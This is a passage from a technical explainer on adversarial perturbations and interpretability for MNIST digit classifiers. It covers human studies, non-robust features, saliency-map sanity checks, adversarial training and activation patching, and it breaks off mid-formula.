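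The equivalent experiment on MNIST would be easy to run, but its result would need careful interpretation. With a perturbation limit of 0.2, a fully inked stroke can fade only to 0.8, and people still read the same digit. A stroke that looks erased in the rescaled picture is slightly faded in the image itself. If this fading changes the classifier's answer, the classifier is responding to a real part of the digit, but that response fails the stability test.

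### Turning a 3 into an 8

*Through a Steerable Lens* (Mahdisoltani, Mahdisoltani et al., 2025) restricts the kind of change an attack can make, whereas ordinary attacks limit how much the pixels change. It represents an image with a complex steerable pyramid, which splits the image into small wave-like patches at several sizes and orientations. Each patch has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the exact position of its light and dark parts). Changing only the phases moves or bends strokes without altering the strength of any patch.

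The method computes the gradient towards a target class only once, converts it into a phase shift for every patch, and then applies increasing multiples of that shift. With a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, the top and bottom openings of a 3 gradually closed, turning it into an 8, and a 5 developed a closed loop at the bottom and became a 6. Following the gradient in pixel space often just added noise or made the image lighter or darker.

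In these morphs, the digit people read changes along with the classifier's answer, so they are not adversarial perturbations. But the same kind of gradient that produces haze when every pixel can change produces a closed loop when only the positions of strokes can change. This suggests that the classifier's scores are sensitive to whether strokes form a closed loop, which may be a genuine feature.

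How much the classifier depends on closure is unclear, because the restriction rules out the faint, scattered changes that an ordinary attack exploits. The result may look sensible largely because of the pyramid, not the network. In a simpler test, the network had to identify the direction in which a white disc was displaced from the centre. The morphs moved the white area in the right direction but distorted the disc. Mahdisoltani and colleagues conclude that the network responds to the centre of mass and ignores the outline. But the distortion could also come from stretching one gradient over a long distance, which they list among the method's limitations. They leave a numerical measure of faithfulness to future work, so for now the MNIST evidence consists of selected examples.

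### Can people guess the wrong answer?

If perturbations contain parts of the target digit, people should be able to identify that digit. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested this with 100 altered MNIST digits that LeNet, an early convolutional network, misclassified. The images came from Papernot and colleagues' saliency-based attack.

Each of 200 online participants saw altered digits one at a time, next to a set of clean ones, and tried to pick the digit the machine had mistaken each one for. The altered digit's original identity was not an option, which left nine choices. Zhou and Firestone report that 89% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict, and that 73% of the images drew more agreement than chance. According to the 2018 preprint of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, these figures cover the 164 participants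 who gave complete data and did not click too fast, and excluding the others did not affect the pattern.

This is consistent with the usual finding that people still read the original digit. A person can see a 4 and also say that the added marks look a bit like part of a 9, but a classifier with ten outputs cannot express that distinction. Zhou and Firestone make the same distinction when they compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog.

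The 89% is the share of participants who did better than chance by any amount, so it does not show how often they agreed with the machine. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found that the average participant agreed with the machine on the digits 16% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing.

A short calculation shows the two figures are compatible. Someone guessing blindly on 100 images with nine options each would average about 11 matches, so 12 or more is above chance. If every participant had a 16% chance of matching on each image, about 89% of them would reach 12, but so would about 43% of blind guessers. The participants as a group did pick up something from the images, but only enough for about five more matches per hundred than guessing would give.

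People also had a better chance with these images than they would with most attacks. Zhou and Firestone note that the attack sometimes changed as many as 14% of the pixels and often covered important parts of the digit. In an MNIST image, 14% is about 110 pixels, far more than it takes to close the top of a 4. Some of the images may well have contained a visible piece of another digit, but the low average agreement suggests that most did not contain one clear enough to determine people's choices.

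Dujmović and colleagues raised a further objection after testing people on images made to fool an ImageNet classifier. People chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong answers were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the wrong answers shared colours or shapes with the image, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They had apparently used superficial similarities to rule out unlikely options. This objection is weaker for the digits, because all nine wrong answers were available every time and nobody could make the choice easier by selecting which ones to include.

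They also tested meaningless patterns that an MNIST network confidently classified as digits. Agreement was slightly above chance for patterns with regular structure and at chance for noise-like patterns. The results show that an MNIST network can be confident about a pattern in which people find no trace of the digit. But these patterns were not perturbed digits, so they are not direct evidence about cases where a classifier takes a 4 for a 9.

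The two groups disagree about why people fail to see such patterns. In the preprint, Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could decipher faint changes spread over every pixel, but argue that the limits of human eyesight may explain this, rather than a difference in how people recognise objects. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtle perturbations of natural images have some influence on people. Dujmović and colleagues reply to Zhou and Firestone that many attacks use changes that people can see clearly but ignore. This seems right for MNIST, where the perturbations appear as visible grey patches.

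### Features that predict the class but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) start from the data rather than from what people see, and argue that ordinary training sets contain patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Because training rewards only accuracy, a network learns these patterns, which an attacker can exploit, along with more robust ones.

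Their definitions use two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. In words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for each image:

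E[inf over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

Here, the infimum (inf) is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive ρ, but its worst-case average is below zero.

Suppose the region at the top of a 4 or 9 has 30 pixels, and the ink there is equal to ten full pixels in every 9 and two in every open 4. If the classes are equally common, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 4, so the scaled feature is +1 for a 9 and −1 for a 4. With y = +1 for 9s, its usefulness is 1. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can shift the total by three full pixels, or 0.75 on the scaled feature. The worst-case average is then 0.25, so the feature is still robustly useful. If the attacker can change each pixel by 0.2, the shift is 1.5 and the worst-case average is −0.5, so the feature is non-robust.

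These formulas do not depend on whether people can understand a feature. The ink at the top of a 9 is easy to understand, yet it counts as non-robust at the larger perturbation budget, even though Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans.

The theory also offers an explanation for Szegedy and colleagues' finding that perturbations made for one network often fool another. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features affects both.

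### Learning from mislabelled images

The best-known evidence for the theory is an experiment in which a network learns from images that all appear to have the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 photographs, not on digits:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, for example labelling every dog as a cat.
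3. Add a small perturbation that makes the classifier give the target class.
4. Replace the image's true label with the target class.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these altered images and their new labels.
6. Test it on the ordinary test images with their true labels.

The training set in step 5 looks completely mislabelled to a person, but Menn, Feng and Lee report that the new classifier trained on it reached up to 63.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing that helps with those photographs. A web summary of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* gives an accuracy of about 44% for CIFAR when the wrong labels follow a fixed rule.

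The lower figure is more impressive. With random targets, the visible object in a training image is almost unrelated to its new label, so the new classifier gains little from using it. With a fixed rule, the visible object predicts the new label perfectly. A classifier that learned to label visible dogs as cats would do the same on ordinary test images and score close to zero. To reach 44%, the new classifier must have relied on the perturbations strongly enough to outweigh the visible objects.

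In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a network trained to resist perturbations and built new images that kept only the patterns this network used. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer's activations matched those for the training image. Ordinary training on the new images produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they built the images from an ordinary network instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance to attack. So the patterns in the training data can affect robustness even when the training method stays the same.

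### The dispute over what the perturbations carry

The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations can contain patterns that help to classify new images, but it doesn't show that people would fail to recognise those patterns. Menn and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that a perturbation aimed at a class contains faint human-identifiable features of that class, and that the new classifier learns from those. For example, if someone added a pale loop and a stem to thousands of 4s, 7s and 1s and labelled them all 9, a new classifier could learn to respond to loops and stems. It would then do well on real 9s using only patterns that people recognise as parts of the digit.

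*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls it an "unavoidable conclusion" of the human guessing experiments and the relabelling experiment, taken together, that the features behind adversarial sensitivity are not just overfitting or noise. It also says that humans cannot recognise these features. The two sets of experiments are in tension on this second claim, because the better people are at guessing the machine's answer, the less reason there is to think that they cannot recognise the features.

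The conclusion is also too strong because some adversarial examples do not exploit non-robust features. Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples of this kind, so a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this result and say that their findings do not rule out other sources of adversarial examples. They make the narrower but still important claim that networks will stay vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and training does nothing to discourage their use.

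The definition of a useful, non-robust feature also has a problem, which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. It would include a detector that combines a sound response to closed loops with a useless, easily disturbed response to haze, even though an attack would exploit only the useless part. They argue that their experiments rule this out as the explanation for CIFAR-10, since a classifier trained on such perturbations would learn the useless part and fail on ordinary images. That argument covers only the perturbations they tested, so a digit classifier could still contain mixed detectors.

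Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found, also on natural images, that non-robust features transfer poorly to other learning tasks. A closed loop should help with many tasks, such as grouping similar digits or filling in a missing part of one. A pattern that helps only with assigning labels looks more like a shortcut for that task. The relabelling result still stands, but this finding weakens the inference that a pattern belongs to the object because it predicts the label.

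*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different explanation, based on how networks pack many features into few dimensions.

### Telling the cases apart on digits

Two of these methods, applied to the same MNIST perturbations, could distinguish between the possibilities. One is to strengthen the perturbation and ask people which digit it adds, and the other is the relabelling experiment. The table gives the expected results for a perturbation aimed at a chosen class.

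| What the perturbation mainly contains | People can name the target digit | Relabelled training works on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| A faint part of the target digit | Yes | Yes |
| A predictive pattern that people ignore | No | Yes |
| A pattern that works only for that network | No | No |

The evidence that perturbations contain faint digit parts is the most direct, because it comes from MNIST itself. The averaged perturbations contain stroke-like shapes, though this result may exaggerate what the networks share. People can sometimes guess the target from a heavily altered digit, but this effect is small and was found under favourable conditions.

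The strong evidence for predictive patterns that people ignore comes from CIFAR-10. MNIST has some plausible candidates, such as the low foot of a centred 9, but many of its pixels are blank in nearly every image, and a pixel that hardly varies can't predict much. Colour photographs have texture and background everywhere, so they can contain more such patterns. The 44% and 63.3% figures therefore can't substitute for results on digits.

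Those blank areas make the remaining case likely, in which a perturbation contains neither part of a digit nor a useful pattern. With one of Tanay and Griffin's tilted classifiers for 3s and 7s, ink that didn't touch the digit could change the answer. Such ink is not part of a 7, and it hardly helps to predict one. A new classifier could learn to associate it with 7s, but ordinary test images contain almost none of it.

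## Saliency maps: which pixels a digit classifier depends on

Ink well away from a 7 can change one classifier's answer but not another's, and nobody can tell from the image alone which classifier will be affected. Saliency maps are the usual tool for finding out. Papernot and colleagues used one to choose which pixels to change in an attack, but most people use them to explain an answer a network has already given. If a network labels a perturbed 4 as a 9, a good map should show whether the label depends on the top of the digit, the foot of the stem or haze in the background.

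### Three formulas and a two-pixel image

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give formulas for three common maps. Let S(x) be the score of interest for an image x. The input gradient gives pixel i the value

∂S/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gains ink. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the amount of ink already there:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

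Integrated gradients needs a second image, the baseline x̄, which represents the absence of the features and is often blank. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies by the difference between the two:

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα.

Over all pixels, these values add up to S(x) − S(x̄).

To compare the three, take an image with only two pixels. Pixel 1 is where the cross-bar of a 4 sticks out past the stem, and pixel 2 is in the gap at the top. Let the score be the lead of class 4 over class 9:

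S = 4 · min(x₁, 0.5) − 3 · x₂.

Adding ink to the cross-bar increases class 4's lead until the pixel is half full, and adding ink to the gap always reduces it. An open 4, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, has a lead of 2.

| Map for the open 4 | Cross-bar pixel | Gap pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −3 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, blank baseline | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, fully inked baseline | 0 | 3 |

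The gradient is zero at the cross-bar because slightly more or less ink there makes no difference, yet erasing the cross-bar completely would remove the whole lead. Integrated gradients was designed to address this problem, called saturation. It gives the cross-bar its full 2 points when the baseline is blank. With a fully inked baseline, the cross-bar gets 0 and the gap gets 3, because the image now differs from the baseline at the gap. All of these values are correct, but the gradient measures the effect of a small change in ink, while integrated gradients measures the effect of changing the image from a chosen baseline. A picture of the map doesn't show which method or baseline was used.

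The blank gap at the top of an open 4 is evidence for a 4, because ink there would make the digit look like a 9. Gradient times input can't show this because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, which is zero at every blank pixel. Integrated gradients with a blank baseline also gives these pixels zero, so both methods leave out most of an MNIST image. A reader who sees only the strokes marked may conclude that the network uses only the strokes, but blank pixels would be unmarked even if the network depended on them.

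### Which score the map explains

Even with the method fixed, a map for one logit can differ a great deal from a map for the difference between two. Suppose a network has these logits for classes 4 and 9, where s is the ink at a pixel on the stem and g is the ink at a pixel in the gap:

z₄ = 2 + 5s − g and z₉ = 5s + 2g.

Of the stem and the gap, only the gap affects the choice between 4 and 9. The gradient of z₄ − z₉ is −3 at the gap and 0 at the stem, because ink on the stem raises both logits equally. The stem looks much more important if we use the gradient of z₄ alone, which is 5 at the stem and −1 at the gap.

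Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that a single class score (logit) may carry no information about the decision, whereas differences between scores do. Roughly, the saliency map for the 4 logit shows what makes the image a 4, and the map for the difference between that logit and its nearest rival shows what separates the two classes. When an attack makes the classifier read a 4 as a 9, the difference map is the relevant one.

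A viewer may not notice that a gradient-times-input map was computed for the wrong output logit. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows these maps for several logits of an MNIST network, using the same image of a 3, and the 3 is clearly visible in every map. The shape comes from the image, because multiplying by the input sets the blank background to zero for every logit.

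### A 4 that a small network took for a 9

Kumar's tiny networks each have a single output, so there is no logit to choose. He computed saliency maps for a network with 24 hidden units trained on 4s and 9s. The important pixels lay on the vertical stem and cross-bar for a correctly classified 4, and on the loop and stem for a correctly classified 9. For a 4 misclassified as a 9, the cross-bar had little importance, and the important pixels were on the upper part of the stem and in the empty space next to it. Kumar calls this a "smoking gun" showing that the network made the mistake because it failed to use the cross-bar.

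The maps are suggestive, but they don't establish that conclusion. The error occurred without an attack, so it may have little in common with errors that an attacker causes. Each map also covers only one image, and a faint cross-bar might be just as common among the 4s that the network gets right. Finally, a network can depend on a pixel that has low importance in a gradient map, as the saturated cross-bar in the two-pixel example shows.

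The empty space next to the upper stem is also where a 9 would have its loop. A classifier that checks whether the top is closed should be sensitive to ink there, so this part of the map could come from a sensible detector that gave the wrong result on an untidy digit.

Kumar covered random 7 by 7 patches of the images with blank pixels, and the 24-unit network's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.847 on the covered images. The patches could fall anywhere, so this score doesn't isolate the effect of covering the cross-bar. A direct test of his explanation would compare the effect of covering the cross-bar in many correctly classified 4s with the effect of covering an equally large piece of stroke elsewhere in the same images.

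### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, replace the scores with a search for a small set of pixels that is enough for the decision. A sufficient input subset is a set of pixels that keeps the class probability at or above a threshold when every other pixel is masked, and that no longer does so if any one of its own pixels is masked too. For MNIST they used a threshold of 0.7. The algorithm needs only the network's outputs:

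1. Start with the whole image. Try masking each pixel in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss lowers the probability least.
2. Repeat with the remaining pixels until all of them are masked, and record the order.
3. Restore pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the probability reaches the threshold. The restored pixels form one subset.
4. Mask that subset and repeat the procedure on the other pixels. Stop when they can no longer reach the threshold.

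Ordering the pixels of a 28 by 28 image once takes 784 + 783 + … + 1 runs of the network, or about 308,000. The search is greedy, so it may miss a smaller subset.

Masking here means setting a pixel to its average value over the data. Carter and colleagues found that masking with zeros affected predictions more, which made it a poor way to represent missing information. Using the average also lets blank pixels contribute to a class's score. If the gap pixel in the two-pixel example has an average value of 0.4, leaving it blank instead of masking it adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points to the score for class 4. The gap can therefore belong to a sufficient subset for a 4, though gradient times input would always leave it out.

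In one example, Carter and colleagues perturbed a correctly classified 9 with the Carlini–Wagner attack until the network confidently labelled it a 4, and the collection of sufficient pixel subsets changed drastically. Some change was inevitable, because pixels sufficient for a 9 should differ from pixels sufficient for a 4. The location of the new subsets is more informative. If they consist of strokes that the attack left unchanged, the original 9 already contained evidence for a 4, and the attack mainly removed the evidence against it. If they consist of faint ink in the background, the attack added the evidence for a 4. Counting both kinds of subset across many attacked digits would help distinguish between the possibilities described in the previous section.

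The method gives clearer results when used to compare networks. Carter and colleagues collected the subsets for 4s from a convolutional network and a fully connected network of similar accuracy. The convolutional network's subsets were mostly connected pieces of stroke covering a small part of the digit, while the fully connected network's were pixels scattered throughout it. Subsets from one network were typically not sufficient for the other. One common pattern for the convolutional network was a pair of parallel slanted lines, which they say never occurs in other digits. They point out that a network that classifies such a fragment as a 4 could mistake some other handwritten character for a 4.

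The parallel lines therefore predict 4s well within MNIST, even though they are a poor definition of the digit. But a few strokes on an average-grey background look unlike anything in the training set. The network's 70% probability on such an image may depend on how it happens to treat unfamiliar inputs, so it is limited evidence that the strokes are sufficient for the classification.

### Tests where the answer is known

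With ordinary digits, nobody knows in advance which pixels a network uses, so it is hard to tell whether a plausible saliency map is correct. Several groups have avoided this problem by designing the data so that they know which pixels the network uses.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image stacks two 28 by 28 blocks in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square with diagonals in every image, so it carries no information about the class. The trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged. An accurate saliency map should therefore mark only the digit.

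The input gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks places where other images have their digit, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they put the digit at the top of every image, and the gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit and not the null block. Shah and colleagues also proved, for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer, that there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large everywhere the signal can appear, including places where a given image has no signal.

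The non-zero gradient in the null block correctly indicates that a slight change there would move the logit, which is what an attacker wants to know. It doesn't mean that the decision depends on what the block currently contains. Most summaries of saliency maps conflate these two claims, but on BlockMNIST only the first is true of the null block.

A second way to test a method is to plant a spurious cue and check whether the method finds it. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, put a small x in the top-left corner of half the 0s in MNIST's training set and relabelled those images as 1s. In another version, they put a c-shaped mark in the top-right corner of half the 8s and relabelled them as 9s. The trained convolutional networks classified clean digits almost perfectly but misclassified all the marked ones.

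To look for the cues, Borji and Lin used a method from neuroscience. They gave a network a million images of random noise, sorted them by predicted class and averaged each group. If ink in the top-right corner favours class 9, noise images with extra ink there are more likely to be classified as 9s, so the corner stands out in that group's average. Both marks showed up strongly in the noise averages, but only faintly in the average input gradient over the training images.

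This was an easy case, since a solid mark in a normally blank corner stands out far more than a stem that ends one row lower. The averages also describe the whole network, not its decision on one image, and their appearance is a poor guide to how much information they contain. For a normal convolutional network, the averages for 0 to 7 looked like digits, but the ten averages classified only 25.8% of the test digits correctly when used as templates. For a logistic regression classifier, the averages didn't look like digits, yet they classified 47.6% correctly.

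### Maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps without a planted cue, by destroying what the network had learned and checking whether the map changed. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, which left it no better than guessing on test images. A map that looks the same after either change can't explain anything the network learned about digits.

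The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both checks. GradCAM maps the influence of the last convolutional layer's activations instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which makes the picture cleaner. On an MNIST 0, it still marked most of the digit as positive evidence when the network had learned random labels.

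Randomising the weights scrambled the signs of the values in gradient-times-input and integrated-gradients maps, so the rank correlation between the old and new maps dropped to about zero. But the maps still looked much the same, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows for a photograph of a bird. The resemblance is especially strong on MNIST, where the blank background gives every such map the shape of the digit. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces the maps for a 0 and notes that, for most methods, the maps from the properly trained network and the one trained on random labels look very similar, even where they differ on some numerical measures.

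The multiplication by the input seems to be the cause. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left it out of integrated gradients, and the maps then changed when the weights were randomised. For an MNIST network trained on random labels, these maps looked random and showed almost no trace of the digit.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of weight randomisation checks depend on the data. It used images containing several objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. A method may therefore fail the check partly because the images, like those in MNIST, contain only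 one object to highlight. Passing also doesn't guarantee an accurate map, since the plain gradient passed the randomisation checks but still highlighted the null block in BlockMNIST.

Two networks can produce similar saliency maps without computing the same thing. Kumar removed 95% of his network's weights and found that the map for a correctly classified digit hardly changed. He concluded that the smaller network had kept the original's reasoning, but the similar maps don't establish this.

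### Different maps for the same prediction

Saliency maps can also change when the prediction doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues that manipulate maps in this way. The two-pixel score shows why this is possible. With the gap blank and 0.49 of ink on the cross-bar, class 4's lead is 1.96 and the gradient at the cross-bar is 4. With 0.51 of ink, the lead is 2 and the gradient is 0. The change in ink is too small to see and barely affects the score, but it removes the cross-bar from the map.

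Networks whose units stay at zero until their input passes a threshold have many such kinks. An attacker can look for a perturbation that crosses kinks without crossing the decision boundary. An ordinary adversarial perturbation may also cross kinks on its way to the boundary, so part of the difference between the maps for an original 4 and its perturbed version may be unrelated to the wrong answer.

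Changing how the image is stored can have a similar effect. Suppose a program records blank paper as 1 and full ink as 0, and the network's first layer is adjusted so that every output stays the same. In the two-pixel example, the gap pixel now has the value 1 and the gradient 3, so gradient times input gives it 3 instead of 0. The cross-bar still gets 0. The map now highlights the gap, when before it highlighted neither pixel, even though the digit and the classifier's function of the ink are unchanged.

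### What deleting pixels adds

A deletion test checks a saliency map by removing the map's highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the margin falls, then doing the same for the lowest-ranked pixels or random ones. If the map correctly identifies the pixels the decision depends on, removing the highest-ranked ones should lower the margin most. The test applies the earlier dependence test to pixels instead of internal responses.

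The result is hard to interpret because an image with holes in it is not a normal digit. The margin may fall because the network has lost evidence it was using or because the holes themselves are unlike the images it was trained on. The risk of misreading the result is greater when a program searches for the smallest deletion that flips the answer. Carter and colleagues warn that such a search can produce adversarial artefacts, which makes sense because adversarial attacks search in much the same way.

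On MNIST, deletion has two further problems. Erasing ink can change the digit. A 9 without the top of its loop is an open 4, so a classifier that then outputs "4" is correct. Deletion also has no effect on blank pixels, which are already zero, so it cannot show that the gap at the top of a 4 matters. Testing the gap requires adding ink, first too little to make a stroke and then enough to close the top, and asking people which digit they read each time.

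Remove-and-retrain avoids the problem of odd images by masking the chosen pixels in all training and test images and training a new network on them, so the network is tested on the same kind of masked images it was trained on. Shah and colleagues used it to compare a dataset that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients with one that kept only those with the smallest. If large gradients mark the useful pixels, the first dataset should give higher accuracy. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, it gave lower accuracy whenever they kept less than 40% of the pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing, the gradients of ordinary fully connected networks did no better than random rankings at most settings, though they did do better on photographed house numbers.

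These results are evidence against reading gradient maps as lists of important pixels. But the retrained network's accuracy measures how much information about the class the remaining pixels contain, and the original network may not have used that information. This is a serious drawback when studying spurious cues, because a cue can be informative even if the original network doesn't depend on it.

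### Why adversarially trained networks have cleaner maps

Adversarial training means training a network on images that an attack has perturbed to raise its loss. An ordinary network's gradient map usually looks like noise, while an adversarially trained network's map tends to be nearly empty except for recognisable parts of the object. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit and not the null block, so the maps there were more accurate as well as cleaner.

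Etmann and colleagues explained part of this with a two-class linear classifier whose score is w·x. Its gradient map is w for every image. The distance from an image x to the decision boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos δ|,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length and δ is the angle between the image and the map. They call this quantity the alignment. For images of a given length, a larger distance to the boundary therefore means a map that looks more like the image. An open 4 with 100 fully inked pixels has length 10. If the boundary is 2 away, the cosine is 0.2 and the map bears little resemblance to the digit. If it is 5 away, the cosine is 0.5.

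The same relation holds approximately for networks that have no bias terms and whose units output either zero or their input. Biases or more than two classes add extra terms. Etmann and colleagues tested the idea on 16 MNIST networks, made robust to different degrees by penalising large gradients of the loss rather than by adversarial training. Alignment rose with robustness, then levelled off at a typical boundary distance of about 2.4. At that point the constant terms in the score differences suddenly became large, so the comparison with the linear case no longer applied. Within a single MNIST network, digits farther from the boundary also had better-aligned maps. On ImageNet, the link between robustness and alignment held for network averages but not for individual images.

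Alignment is an odd measure of saliency map quality for digits, as Etmann and colleagues partly acknowledge. Weight on blank pixels adds nothing to w·x but increases ‖w‖, so marking the gap in a 4 lowers a map's score. In the worked example, closing the top of the 4 with ten pixels of ink gives a 9 only about 3.2 away. A linear classifier that labels both correctly must have its boundary between them, so its alignment on the 4 can be at most about 3.2 out of a possible 10.

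*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a derivation for why the maps are so sparse, which alignment doesn't explain. As in the linear account, the damage from an attack with a limit on the largest pixel change is proportional to the sum of the absolute gradient values. Training against such attacks therefore acts like a penalty on that sum, the L1 norm of the gradient.

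A penalty on the L1 norm favours maps with many zeros. Suppose two classes differ by 1 at pixel A and by 0.5 at pixel B, and the classifier's weights must separate them by 1 in total. Weights of 1 and 0 do this, as do 0.8 and 0.4. The first pair has the smaller sum of absolute weights (1 versus 1.2), so an L1 penalty favours using pixel A alone. The second pair has the smaller Euclidean length (about 0.89 versus 1), so a penalty on length favours spreading the weight over both pixels.

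Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes and networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the width of the network grow, and the perturbation budget and the usual penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that has the smallest combination of average L1 norm and complexity among those with the lowest achievable loss. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training, not the usual form. In experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training against attacks with a limit on the largest pixel change lowered the L1 norm and made the maps sparser. Consistent with the argument, training against attacks with a limit on Euclidean length did not increase sparsity. Lunk and colleagues ran no such test on MNIST.

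The L1 penalty favours whichever pixels separate the classes with the least total weight, whether they belong to the digit or to a cue that merely accompanies it. Suppose pixel A is part of a black mark added to the corner of every 9, and pixel B is part of the bar at the top. A small perturbation cannot erase the mark, just as it cannot erase the low foot of a 9, so adversarial training does not discourage the classifier from using the mark. The L1 penalty would put all the weight on the mark, and the gradient map would be sparse and stable and would accurately show that the classifier depends on a spurious cue.

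## Activation analysis: what hidden units respond to under a perturbation

A saliency map can show that a classifier depends on the ink at the top of a 9. It can't show whether that ink acts through a detector for closed loops or through a unit that merely adds up grey. The three tests for a genuine feature concern internal responses, so applying them means looking at the hidden units. For a 4 that a perturbation has turned into a 9, the analysis has four steps:

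1. Run the network on the clean digit and on the perturbed one, and record the activations of a chosen layer each time.
2. Subtract the clean activations from the perturbed ones.
3. Multiply each difference by the unit's effect on the margin.
4. Intervene. Run the network again on one of the two images, replace some activations with those from the other run, and check whether the answer changes. This is activation patching.

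### A network with three hidden units

Suppose the last hidden layer has only three units. One responds to the stem, one to ink at the top, and one to the cross-bar that sticks out past the stem. The class 4 score minus the class 9 score is a weighted sum of the three activations.

| Unit | Clean 4 | Perturbed 4 | Change | Weight | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 5.0 | 8.0 | +3.0 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
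| Top | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 | −3 | −3.0 |
| Cross-bar | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

The perturbation lowers class 4's lead over class 9 from 2.0 to −1.2, so the network classifies the image as a 9. The stem unit changes most, but both digits have a stem, and its change slightly raises the lead. Restoring the top unit's clean value in the perturbed run raises the lead to 1.8, which returns the classification to 4. Restoring only the cross-bar unit gives a lead of −0.7, and restoring only the stem unit gives −1.5.

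These units feed directly into the logits, so their effect on the logits can be calculated from the weights, and the intervention only confirms it. For an earlier layer, the gradient has to be used in place of the weight. The intervention is needed there because the gradient-based estimate can be wrong when the perturbation pushes later units across their thresholds.

The intervention identifies the unit that flips the answer, but not what that unit detects. The top unit's activation tripled on the perturbed 4 even though a reader still sees an open top, so the unit fails the stability test regardless of its name.

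### What would make a unit a "loop detector"

In a fully connected network, a first-layer unit's weights can be displayed as an image showing where ink raises or lowers its activation. Deeper units take other units' activations as input, so their weights can't be displayed this way. Researchers usually study these units by looking for the images that activate them most strongly.

To build a linear probe, a researcher labels images by whether they have a property, such as a closed top, then trains a linear classifier to predict the label from a layer's activations. If the probe works on new images, a weighted sum of the activations can predict the property. But the network may never use that sum, and the probe may rely on another feature that correlates with the property. For example, a probe trained on 9s and open 4s could succeed by detecting the low foot of the 9 rather than its closed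 top.

Probes can also show how an attack affects different layers. In an exploratory experiment with photographs of fruit, researchers perturbed a picture of a lemon until the network labelled it a tomato. The output of a probe for "sphere" rose in the last layer but did not change in the first layer or in a middle one. The researchers were not fully confident that their probes measured the concepts they were named after.

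Szegedy and colleagues examined the method of strongly activating images. They took a convolutional network trained on MNIST and searched the test set for the images that maximise

⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩,

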